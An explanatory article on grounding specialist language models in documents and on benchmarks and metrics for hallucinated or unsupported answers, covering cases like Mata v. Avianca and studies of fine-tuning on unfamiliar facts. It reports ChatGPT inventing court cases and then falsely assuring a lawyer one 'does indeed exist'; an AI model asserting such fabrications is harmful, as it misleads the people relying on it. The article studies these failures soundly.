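# Grounding Specialist Language Models in Documents, and Testing Them with Misleading Questions

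## What it means to ground a specialist model

A specialist language model is one that developers have adapted to a single professional or scientific field, such as medicine, law, finance or chemistry. They do this by training the model further on the field's texts, supplying it with documents when a question arrives, or both. Grounding means trying to base the model's answers on identifiable sources in the field, so that a reader can check an answer against the guideline, judgment or drug label behind it. Many studies use the word more narrowly, to mean only supplying documents.

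### Language models and their weights

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and calculates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "Warfarin thins the", a good model assigns most of the probability to "blood". To write a paragraph, the program picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A two-hundred-word answer takes a few hundred repetitions.

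The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. The model reads a very large amount of text and predicts each token from the ones before it, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that came next slightly more probable. Further training on sample conversations and graded answers teaches the model to answer questions. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

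The model holds everything it has retained about warfarin in those numbers. They contain no readable entry for warfarin and no record of which textbook a fact came from. In *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, a survey of systems that combine models with document search, Sunil, V and colleagues (2026) call this parametric knowledge, since weights are also called parameters, and stress that it is static. If a medical body revises a guideline in June, a model whose training ended in May will not include the revision.

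A language model can write fluent text that is false because it is trained to produce probable text, and probable text need not be true. English grammar, the tone of a medical leaflet and the layout of a legal citation appear very often in the training data, so the model reproduces them reliably. The ruling in an obscure appeal may appear twice, or never. If a user asks about that ruling, the model still assigns every possible token a probability and the program still picks one, so the result may be a smooth sentence that cites an invented case. The wording may not reveal the error. A model can also answer "I do not know", but only if training has made that a likely response to that sort of question. Sunil and colleagues use the usual term, hallucinations, for "plausible-sounding but factually incorrect outputs", though other researchers define it differently.

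### Two routes from a literature to a model

Domain training continues the training of a general model on a field's own material, such as journal articles and examination questions for a medical model, or statutes and judgments for a legal one. This changes the weights so that the model is more likely to produce the field's vocabulary and settled facts. But the literature is mixed in with everything else the weights encode, so the model's answers come without sources, and developers have to train it again when the field's consensus changes.

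Retrieval does not change the model's weights. A search program searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, for the passages that seem most relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The model then generates its answer as a continuation of that text. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Sunil and colleagues point out that operators can add new facts without retraining the model, and that users can trace an answer back to particular documents. They also credit retrieval with reducing hallucinations, though that benefit depends on the search finding the right passage and the answer following it, neither of which is certain.

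### Warfarin and ibuprofen

A patient, nurse or pharmacist might ask a specialist model, "Can a patient on warfarin take ibuprofen?" Warfarin is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting, and doctors prescribe it to people at risk of dangerous clots. Ibuprofen is a painkiller sold without a prescription, one of the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs). *Shared Decision-Making for Drug-Drug Interactions* cites studies in which up to 24% of people taking warfarin had also received a prescription for an NSAID. That figure doesn't include NSAIDs that patients bought without a prescription.

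The short answer is no, unless a doctor has agreed to it, as Britain's National Health Service advises in *Taking warfarin with other medicines and herbal supplements*. A well-grounded answer would add that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. SDCEP's *Bleeding tendencies*, which is Scottish dental prescribing guidance, explains that NSAIDs irritate the gut and make platelets, the cell fragments that plug a wound, less able to clump together. The answer might also give the size of the risk. The Anticoagulation Forum's *NSAIDs and OACs* cites a 2020 meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier studies, which found nearly twice the risk of gastrointestinal bleeding with warfarin plus an NSAID as with warfarin alone.

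A more precise figure for ibuprofen comes from Aarhus University Hospital, where researchers used Danish registries to follow 51,794 people who had received anticoagulants for a blood clot between 2012 and 2022. The European Society of Cardiology's *Risk of internal bleeding doubles when people on anticoagulants take NSAID painkillers* reports 1.79 times the risk of an internal bleed during ibuprofen use, against 3.3 times for diclofenac and 4.1 for naproxen, two other NSAIDs. Warfarin was only one of the anticoagulants the patients took. The researchers saw a similar pattern across the drugs, so the figure is relevant, but an answer that gave 1.79 as the measured risk for warfarin and ibuprofen would go beyond what the study found.

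The NHS instead recommends paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) at the lowest dose that controls the pain. It warns that taking more than four 500 mg tablets every 24 hours for longer than a few days may also slow clotting. An answer that recommended paracetamol without this warning would be accurate but would leave out something the patient needs to know.

The FDA's *Ibuprofen Drug Facts Label*, for over-the-counter ibuprofen in the US, tells people on a blood thinner to ask a doctor or pharmacist before use. This is milder than the NHS's instruction not to take the drug without a doctor's approval. Neither source supports a flat "never", or "yes, with care" as advice to a patient acting alone. The NHS page gives its last review as April 2022 and its next as due in April 2025, so a corpus that still has that copy at the end of 2026 contains advice past its review date. The advice may well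 be unchanged, but a reader can only judge that if the answer shows where it came from.

A misleading version of the question would be, "What is the best ibuprofen dose for a patient on warfarin, since it does not affect bleeding?" The last clause is false, and the request for a dose depends on it. A well-grounded answer would first correct the clause, then say that there is no dose a patient should choose alone, and refer the patient to a doctor or pharmacist, with paracetamol as the usual alternative. If a clinician is asking, the answer can add that the Scottish guidance allows for cases where the combination is necessary and suggests considering a drug to protect the stomach.

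The twin is harder than it looks because a bad answer to it can draw on good documents. The FDA label directs users to the smallest effective dose. A system that repeated that line would quote a real source accurately but leave the patient believing that ibuprofen does not affect bleeding. One sentence in the prescription label even appears to support that belief. In PD-Rx Pharmaceuticals' *IBUPROFEN Tablets, USP* (2025), the passage on warfarin-type drugs begins by saying that several short-term studies failed to show that ibuprofen significantly affected prothrombin times, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The next sentence says that patients on both drugs have bled and that physicians should be cautious. The one after it describes the two drugs' effects on gastrointestinal bleeding as synergistic, so people taking both have a higher risk of a serious bleed than people taking either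 alone. These statements are consistent because a drug can leave the clotting test largely unchanged and still cause bleeding through its effects on the stomach and platelets. But a retrieval system that cut the passage after its first sentence would give the model what looks like evidence for the false premise.

A question can mislead by containing a false premise, planting an invented detail in a realistic case, or asking for something on which the corpus holds no evidence. Such questions differ from jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model produce material that its developer has barred, such as instructions for building a weapon. In the warfarin case, the topic is permitted, the packet contains the warning, and the person asking may sincerely believe the false clause. The harm there comes from an incorrect answer, rather than from a correct one as in a jailbreak. A model that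 refused every request would defeat every jailbreak, but it would not give patients the warning they need about bleeding.

### Invented cases in court

The best-documented harm from unsourced answers has been in law. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted decisions in which a bankruptcy had paused, or "tolled", the time limit. His firm's research service gave only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which then generated text from its weights without searching any database of judgments. Schwartz had assumed it was a kind of "super search engine".

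In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) recounted the prompts Schwartz gave ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that bankruptcy tolled the limit, and it produced that argument without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up." These requests resemble the misleading question about ibuprofen because they assumed that the holdings existed, and ChatGPT's output followed that assumption.

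Six of the decisions that Schwartz's side cited did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named a panel of real judges and had a docket number and a citation to the Federal Reporter, the series that publishes federal appeals decisions, but the number and the citation each belonged to another case. The text began with a claim over the death of one Varghese, then turned to a complaint by a different Varghese, whom the airline had refused to board. It cited both invented and real decisions, and several of the real ones were irrelevant to the point. When Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases. That reply could not verify the case because it came from the same model weights that had produced the invention.

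Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, on the colleague who had signed the filing, and on their firm. He also ordered the lawyers to write to every judge named as an author of the fake opinions. He wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for standing by the cases after both Avianca and the court had failed to find them.

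Many courts have since written similar decisions. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions involving AI-fabricated material. By November 2026 it held more than 2,000 from around the world, as Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave an earlier count of 712, about 90% of them written in 2025.

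The total is not a measure of how unreliable legal AI is, because most of the decisions concern people representing themselves, who often have no training in checking citations and no colleague to do it for them. More than 800 of the decisions involve licensed lawyers, but they are the minority. Law360 Canada describes a similar imbalance in a Canadian search, where self-represented litigants had filed the fictitious cases in 87 of 111 decisions.

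Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database includes a case only if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material, with a few exceptions made at his discretion. It therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed. It also omits filings in which somebody used AI and the citations were sound, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the count.

The count also doesn't separate one kind of tool from another. Many entries list the tool as "unidentified" or its use as "implied", and the tools that are named may be general chatbots or specialist legal products. The entry for *USA v. Burke*, a Florida criminal case, lists Westlaw's AI tools together with a version of GPT-4.5 that does web research, and records 13 false quotations from case law.

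Measuring how often retrieval tools err takes a different kind of study, in which researchers put a fixed set of questions to the tools and grade every answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites one, by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research products built on retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Not all of those errors are invented cases. Hicks points out that an AI tool can also cite a real case for a point the case does not support, and confirming that the case exists will not catch that error.

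## What counts as an unsupported answer, and how it is measured

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues had to define "hallucination" before measuring how often legal research tools produce it, and the companies that sell the tools offered little guidance. One Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for any response that sounds plausible but is completely false. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, which was accurate only in the sense that its links led to real documents. The same answers can appear to have almost no errors or a great many, depending on the definition a grader uses.

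### Four properties of an answer

Faithfulness is agreement with the passages the model received, while factuality is agreement with what is true or established in the field. Completeness is the share of the essential information that an answer contains. A citation is valid if the source exists, the citation's details match it, and it supports the sentence that cites it. The grading instructions in *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark covering legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, split validity into "reference grounding" (the source exists and matches the citation exactly) and "content grounding" (the source fully supports what the answer attributes to it).

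An answer can have some of these properties and lack the rest. Suppose a model without retrieval states that ibuprofen makes platelets less able to clump together. The statement is true but unsupported, because it has no source. Faithfulness does not apply, because the model received no passages. If the model had received a single passage that covered only stomach irritation, the same statement would still be true and unsupported, but it would also be unfaithful.

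A model that accurately summarises an outdated guideline gives an answer that is faithful to its source but wrong. Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, made the legal version of this mistake when it relied on the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that describes *Casey* and that no court has overturned. A check that only compared the answer with the linked document could have passed it.

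Real citations can also fail to back their sentences. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, with a genuine citation. Wilgarten is fictional, and another judge wrote the opinion. (Perhaps the search matched the name "Luther".)

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. If a patient on warfarin asks what will ease a sprained ankle, a model might answer that ibuprofen relieves pain and cite the drug's label. The claim is true and the citation is valid, but the answer leaves out a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment to a particular patient). Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause bleeding. Checking only what the answer says won't reveal the omission, so someone who knows the field has to specify what the answer should include.

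### Correctness and groundedness

Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, and graded the answers by hand. They first rated each answer as correct if it was factually right and relevant, incorrect if it contained any inaccurate information, or a refusal if it declined to answer or answered something else. They then rated the correct answers on groundedness, which concerns the citations for the key factual statements. The table applies their scheme to one of their examples, whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage.

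| Correctness | Groundedness | Example answer | Overall label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded | Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate |
| Correct | Misgrounded | Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated |
| Correct | Ungrounded | Yes, with no citation | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | – | No such right exists | Hallucinated |
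| Refusal | – | The tool declines to answer | Incomplete |

A true answer with a bad citation gets the same label as a false answer, while a true answer with no citation gets a milder one. The bad citation is treated as worse because it misrepresents its source. This makes sense for law, where a lawyer may copy the citation into a filing.

They also define "grounded" more strictly than is usual in computer science, where an answer is grounded if it sticks to the documents supplied, whatever their quality. If a search returns a decision from the wrong jurisdiction and the model reports it accurately, they call the answer misgrounded. The grade covers the search and the model together, which is useful to a buyer, but an engineer can't use it to identify which of the two to fix.

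The scheme handles three of the hard cases well. It labels the true but unsourced answer as incomplete, and the answers with an outdated authority or an irrelevant citation as hallucinated. But it would pass the answer that leaves out a contraindication, because it counts partly complete answers as correct. That rule would need to change in a medical setting.

To find out whether other people could apply the scheme, the researchers gave a fourth grader their written criteria and a sample of 48 answers. The fourth grader chose the same overall label as the original grader 85.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, so researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa, which removes it:

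kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Here it was 0.77, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Grading whole answers by hand is slow, and it treats an answer with one wrong detail like one that is wrong throughout. A common alternative is for a person or a model to split the answer into short statements, find evidence for each, and judge whether the evidence supports it. For example, the sentence "Ibuprofen is an NSAID that raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin but has no effect on platelets" contains three statements. The Scottish dental guidance would support the first two and contradict the third, so the sentence scores two out of three.

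Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, made this a standard measure. They call the short statements atomic facts, and a response's score is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen source supports:

FActScore of a response = supported facts / all facts

A model's score is the average over the responses in which it did not decline to answer. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies and had people check the results against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, 71.5%. Splitting sentences into individual facts mattered because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

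Using FActScore means assuming that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly fit these assumptions, but professional fields often don't. For example, the American label and the British advice on ibuprofen with warfarin differ in strength, and the score would give equal weight to the facts that ibuprofen is a painkiller and that it can cause bleeding in a patient taking an anticoagulant. FActScore also doesn't account for what an answer leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

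Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, changed two things. Their VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinions and figures of speech, and it uses each claim as a Google query, with a language model judging the claim against up to ten results. It also penalises short answers. Let S be the number of supported claims in a response, C the number of claims extracted from it, and K the number expected of a full answer. Then:

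precision P = S / C

recall R = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims the models produce in that subject area, and average F1@K over all responses. With K at 19, a response with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.79 and a score of 0.77. A response with two claims, both supported, has perfect precision but scores only 0.19.

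This recall measures quantity and is a poor guide to completeness. A response with 19 supported claims has perfect recall even if the twentieth claim, which it omitted, was the contraindication. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) replaces the recall term with the count of supported claims because a median is a poor estimate of how many claims an answer should contain. Studies also define K differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims, which makes full recall easier to reach, so VeriScores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

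VeriScore also uses "unsupported" loosely, counting both claims that search results contradict and claims for which the results are inconclusive. When people checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, they found that the search results supported 55% and contradicted under 3%. The results were inconclusive for nearly all the rest, often because the claim was too vague or no result mentioned part of it. A low score may therefore mean that the model wrote falsehoods, or only that the Google results were inconclusive.

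### Counting valid citations

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, adapted the same formula to references. They needed it for SciFactCheck, a benchmark on which they compared science-trained models with the general models behind them. Each model wrote a paragraph on a scientific concept and then listed references for it. If a model lists n references, of which v are valid, and M is the median number that all the models list, then:

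precision P = v / n

recall R = the smaller of v / M and 1

CiteVal = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

In SciFactCheck, M was 5. A model that gives five references, two of them valid, has a precision and a recall of 0.4, so it scores 0.40. A model that gives only two references, both valid, has the same recall but a precision of 1, so it scores 0.57. The second model scores higher because it invented no references, but it still scores below 1 because it gave fewer than five.

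The score can also rank answers in an order that a lawyer would find odd. Ten references with five valid ones have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.67, so a list with five fabrications beats the shorter list with none. That ranking may suit a researcher who looks up every reference and wants five real leads, but Steven Schwartz, who filed ChatGPT's invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, would have been better off with the two valid references on the shorter list.

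"Valid" in CiteVal means only that the work exists. The program looks up the title or digital identifier in CrossRef, a register of scholarly publications, and accepts the reference if the titles are at least 90% similar. It ignores authors, year and journal because these often differ between genuine records. In a manual check of 115 references, it was right about 90% of them, accepting eight fabrications and rejecting three real works. But ten of the real works had nothing to do with the concept they were supposed to support. CiteVal does not test whether a work supports the text, as Abu Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, so it would catch an error like *Varghese*, the nonexistent airline case, but miss one like *Luther v. Locke*.

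### Small error rates in long answers

A low error rate per claim can still leave many answers with a mistake in them. If an answer makes 20 statements, each with an independent 0.97 probability of being right, the probability that all of them are right is 0.97^20, or about 0.54, so nearly half of such answers contain at least one error. This is partly why longer answers do badly when graders judge each answer as a whole. The Westlaw tool that Magesh and colleagues tested had the highest hallucination rate of the three products and wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI.

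Real errors are not independent. Min and colleagues found that facts late in a biography were less accurate than facts near the start, probably in part because one mistake leads to another. When errors cluster in the same answers, fewer answers contain an error. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports hallucination rates per claim and per answer for eight systems that answered questions about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and a national civil code. GPT-5 with keyword search made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and 1.5% of them were hallucinated, meaning that the reference text contradicted them or left them open. If these errors were independent, about 24% of answers would contain at least one. The actual figure was 20.1% (30 of 149 answers), and half of those 30 contained more than one.

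Both 1.5% and 20.1% correctly describe the same answers. The claim rate is useful to a developer comparing two versions of a system, but someone acting on a single answer needs the answer rate.

### How far to trust the graders

All these figures are reliable only if the person or program judging each claim judges it correctly. Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested this in a pilot with 958 claims about 50 scientific concepts. Two annotators in each of five broad fields, all with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, decided whether each claim was scientifically worth checking and, if so, whether the reference material supported it. They agreed on what was worth checking 77% of the time, with a kappa of 0.29. On the 654 claims that both thought worth checking, they agreed about support 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.30, which is considered only fair. A kappa of 0.30 at 72% agreement means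 that chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement.

Many of the annotators' disagreements were about what a claim meant. One disputed claim was that silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for medical implants, with no comparison given. Another was that migration caused by climate change can create fertile ground for conflict. One annotator found this too vague to check, while the other read "conflict" broadly. Agreement on whether claims were supported was highest in the life sciences, at 0.57, and close to chance in the arts and humanities, at 0.06.

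VeriScore's agreement with the annotators was 0.27, almost as high as that between two humans. For OpenFActScore, an open-source version of FActScore, the figure was 0.05. The annotators relied mainly on search results that VeriScore had retrieved, which probably raised VeriScore's agreement with them. Those results were sometimes poor evidence. In the arts and humanities, VeriScore drew on Facebook more often than on any other site.

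OpenFActScore had a different limitation. It used a small model, Gemma-7B, to check each claim against a single survey article on the concept, so a true claim that the article didn't mention would count as unsupported. The 0.05 is therefore good evidence against that set-up but weaker evidence against claim-by-claim checking in general.

Other studies report much better agreement when the evidence is short and fixed. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two annotators and a model judged whether 70 clinical claims followed from the verbatim quotes attached to them. Kappa was between 0.81 and 0.86 for every pairing, and both annotators accepted all 30 claims that the model had judged fully supported. The model judge in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which classified citation failures in search-based systems, agreed with the majority of three annotators with kappas of 0.79 to 0.88. Models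 seem to be able to compare a claim with a quotation about as well as people can. Deciding whether a loosely worded claim is true, using whatever a search turns up, is much harder for both. The experts in *NewsBench* (2026) reached only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, when they judged whether claims in AI-written news were factual.

A model judge that agrees well with people can still raise the reported error rate by being stricter. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares three model judges with two annotators who labelled separate samples. All three judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims. But GPT-5.2, one of the three, rejected 12 claims that the other annotator accepted, apparently because it was less tolerant of overstatement. Neither the model nor the annotator was clearly wrong, but a study using GPT-5.2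 would report more unsupported claims.

Other errors are systematic. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-tested five automatic measures on 11 datasets and found that they disagreed with each other and often misjudged how good a system was. They were biased against heavily paraphrased text and against answers that drew on distant parts of a document. This matters for specialist models because a good explanation for a patient paraphrases heavily, and a good legal answer may combine a definition at the start of a statute with an exception near the end. The study tested older measures than today's, so the size of the bias may have changed.

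*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that averaging several judges does not solve the problem, because a consensus of judges with different thresholds is still not checked against the truth. It proposes comparing the judge with human labels and putting bounds on its remaining error. But human labels contain mistakes too. In *DeepFact* (2026), an automatic checker disagreed with the published labels on 90 of 200 claims from ExpertQA, a set of expert-labelled answers. When experts re-examined 30 of the disputed claims, without knowing which verdict was the checker's, they agreed with the checker on 28. The experts could use search engines and language models, which may have drawn them towards the checker's view, though the margin was large.

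### Claim-level benchmarks in law

Legal researchers have begun to test model judges before relying on them. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three model judges with three human annotators on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model judges were consistent with one another and ranked the three experimental settings in the same order as the humans did, but the pattern of their scores differed from the humans'. On this evidence, a model judge may be reliable enough to rank systems but not to measure how good each one is.

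Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, went further and measured the checker's mistakes. Their benchmark, ClaimRAG-LAW, supplied the questions for the GDPR and civil code study. It separately measures faithfulness (the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support) and recall (the share of a reference answer's claims that the answer contains). This recall comes closer to measuring completeness than VeriScore's does, because it compares the answer with specific content.

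A legal expert labelled 838 valid claims as supported, contradicted or neither, and the researchers ran RefChecker, the program that produced their scores, on the same claims. It did fairly well on supported claims, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 79% on the GDPR and 86% on the civil code. Its scores on contradicted claims were 4.4% and 28.1%. The GDPR set had only seven contradictions, and RefChecker found one of them while wrongly labelling nearly 40 other claims as contradicted. Seven is too few for a precise estimate, but RefChecker also missed two-thirds of the 24 contradictions in the civil code set. Only one expert labelled the claims, so the labels can't be checked against a second expert's.

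This weakness affects the "strict" rates in the GDPR and civil code study by Das and colleagues, which count only contradicted claims and so depend on the label that RefChecker gets wrong most often. For GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% of answers and the ordinary rate is 8.3%. If the strict rate counted a subset of the same errors, it could not be higher, so the two rates must be based on different comparisons, and the strict rates cannot safely be read as a lower limit.

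*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) avoids disputes over labels by building claims whose labels are known in advance. For its benchmark, PARCEL, a model wrote 849 accurate one-line descriptions of New York Court of Appeals decisions, of the kind lawyers put in parentheses after a citation, and then altered them. Reversing the outcome, or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge, produced claims that the decision refutes. Adding a precedent that the court never cited, or the length of a defendant's sentence when the opinion doesn't give it, produced claims that the decision neither supports nor refutes. The labels are reliable only where the model made the changes it was told to make.

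The best of the seven models tested as checkers, each given the full decision, labelled up to 97% of the 3,396 claims correctly. Missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, and plausible but invented citations caused the largest drop in performance. RefChecker did worst on contradictions, so which error is harder to detect evidently depends on the checker and on how the errors arose. PARCEL's contradictions are deliberate reversals, which are probably easier to spot than those a model produces by accident.

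A checker that is right 97% of the time would also be unreliable for measuring the error rate of a system that rarely errs. Three-quarters of PARCEL's claims are faulty by design, but in 1,000 claims from a system with a 1.5% error rate, only about 15 are bad. If the checker is equally accurate on good and bad claims, it will flag nearly all of those 15, along with about 30 of the 985 good ones. About two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms, so an error rate based on them would be roughly three times too high.

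In *LexAgentHallu* (2026), people first write the correct answer to each legal question. A model then turns that answer into a checklist covering 19 types of hallucination, under instructions to add no conclusions of its own. A model judge grades new answers against the checklist, so it doesn't have to work out the law itself. The same method could catch an answer that omits a contraindication, provided the reference answer includes it.

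## Learning a field from its literature through training

Developers can train a model on a field using running text or question-and-answer pairs, and many use one after the other. They hope the model will then answer questions about the field correctly without needing documents.

### How domain training changes the weights

Continued pretraining repeats the model's original training on new text. Its purpose, according to the survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), is to "internalize specialized medical information". An algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicted each token. For a text of T tokens, x_1 to x_T:

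loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_{t−1})

The sum runs over all T tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "Warfarin thins the blood" and the model gave "blood" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the probability was 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The formula has no term for truth, so training on a document makes its claims more probable, whether the document is a retracted paper or a current guideline.

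Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, normally uses the same loss on pairs of questions and answers, and developers usually compute it only on the answer's tokens. This teaches the model how to respond to a question, including the length and tone of its answer. It can also add facts. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) lists it alongside continued pretraining as a way to give a model new knowledge, though how well it does this is disputed.

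Either kind of training is expensive if it updates billions of weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes it cheaper by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices (a table of numbers), the adapted model uses

W′ = W + B × A

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide, so that their product is the same size as W. With 4,096 rows and columns, W has about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they have 65,536 between them, which is 256 times fewer. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) puts the usual saving at two to three orders of magnitude, with a small loss in quality. A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at lower precision, so that a developer can adapt a model with 65 billion weights on a single graphics processor.

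### From BioBERT to MedGemma

The first well-known specialist models were versions of BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words. BioBERT (2019) was BERT with further training on biomedical papers, and LEGAL-BERT (2020) applied the idea to legislation, judgments and contracts. These models could classify a document or pick out the drug names in it, but they weren't built to write answers.

By 2024, developers were adapting models that could generate text. SaulLM-7B was trained on legal text and BioMistral on biomedical papers. Both projects had to deal with forgetting, where further training overwrites what a model could already do. According to *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), SaulLM's developers mixed a little general text into the legal corpus. BioMistral's developers blended the newly trained weights with those of the original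 instruction-tuned model.

Google's MedGemma, a medical adaptation of the general model Gemma 3, learned medicine from text less through the field's literature than through a larger model's answers to medical questions. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) explains that pretraining added medical images with their captions and reports, but no further text-only medical data, because Gemma 3's original training text was already broad and large. Most of the extra medical knowledge in text came from distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's answers and token probabilities. The questions used for distillation came from medical examinations and similar collections, and the larger model wrote about 200,000 more.

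### The case for domain training

Supporters of domain training first point to language. Doll and colleagues chose German medicine as their test case because it has its own clinical terminology, and they argue that a model must also fit local documentation and practice.

They also point to privacy. A hospital may be unwilling or unable to send patient records to a company's servers, and the developers of the strongest commercial models don't let customers run them on their own machines. Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *ECG-LLM*, make this case for smaller open models that a hospital can host itself. Domain training can partly make up for a model's smaller size. Doll and colleagues had a model judge compare answers from their 7-billion-weight model with those from an unadapted general model twice its size. Their model scored 0.26 before domain training and 0.46 after, where 0.5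 would mean parity. However, privacy is an argument for hosting the model locally, and a hospital can host a document search locally too.

A third argument is that knowledge in the weights doesn't depend on a search. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that retrieval is limited by the corpus's coverage, its indexing and the choice of evidence. Domain knowledge is useful even in a system with search, because it helps the model write good queries (*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, 2026). But the same report found that a smaller model with search substantially outperformed a larger one on short factual questions, and the developers of AliceAI leave rare and recent facts to search.

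### Why new facts may lead to false answers

Domain training is supposed to add facts, but adding them may damage what a model has already learned. Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. They used short questions drawn from Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?", and a Google model called PaLM 2-S.

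The researchers first had to find out which questions the model could already answer correctly. They put each question in ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 answers drawn at random according to its probabilities, for a total of 170. If none was right, they classed the fact as unknown. If the most probable answer was right in all ten prompts, they classed the fact as highly known. They had two more classes for facts in between.

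They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training set. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When they stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed its score. With longer training, the unknown facts lowered accuracy. On a set that was half unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes, by which time the model had learned everything in the set.

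Test accuracy fell roughly linearly, by about 0.8 percentage points for each tenth of the training set that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 for each tenth that consisted of known facts it had learned. In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming who founded a company.

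Gekhman and colleagues suggested that when training rewards answers that nothing in the model's weights supports, the model learns to produce more of them. The results of replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" fit this explanation. The retrained model answered only 59% of the test questions but got 61.8% of those right, and longer training no longer reduced its accuracy on the questions it answered.

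The experiment used a single model and one-line answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. After training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, the smallest model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points, from a peak of 93%. Accuracy on these facts did not fall when they trained on known facts alone.

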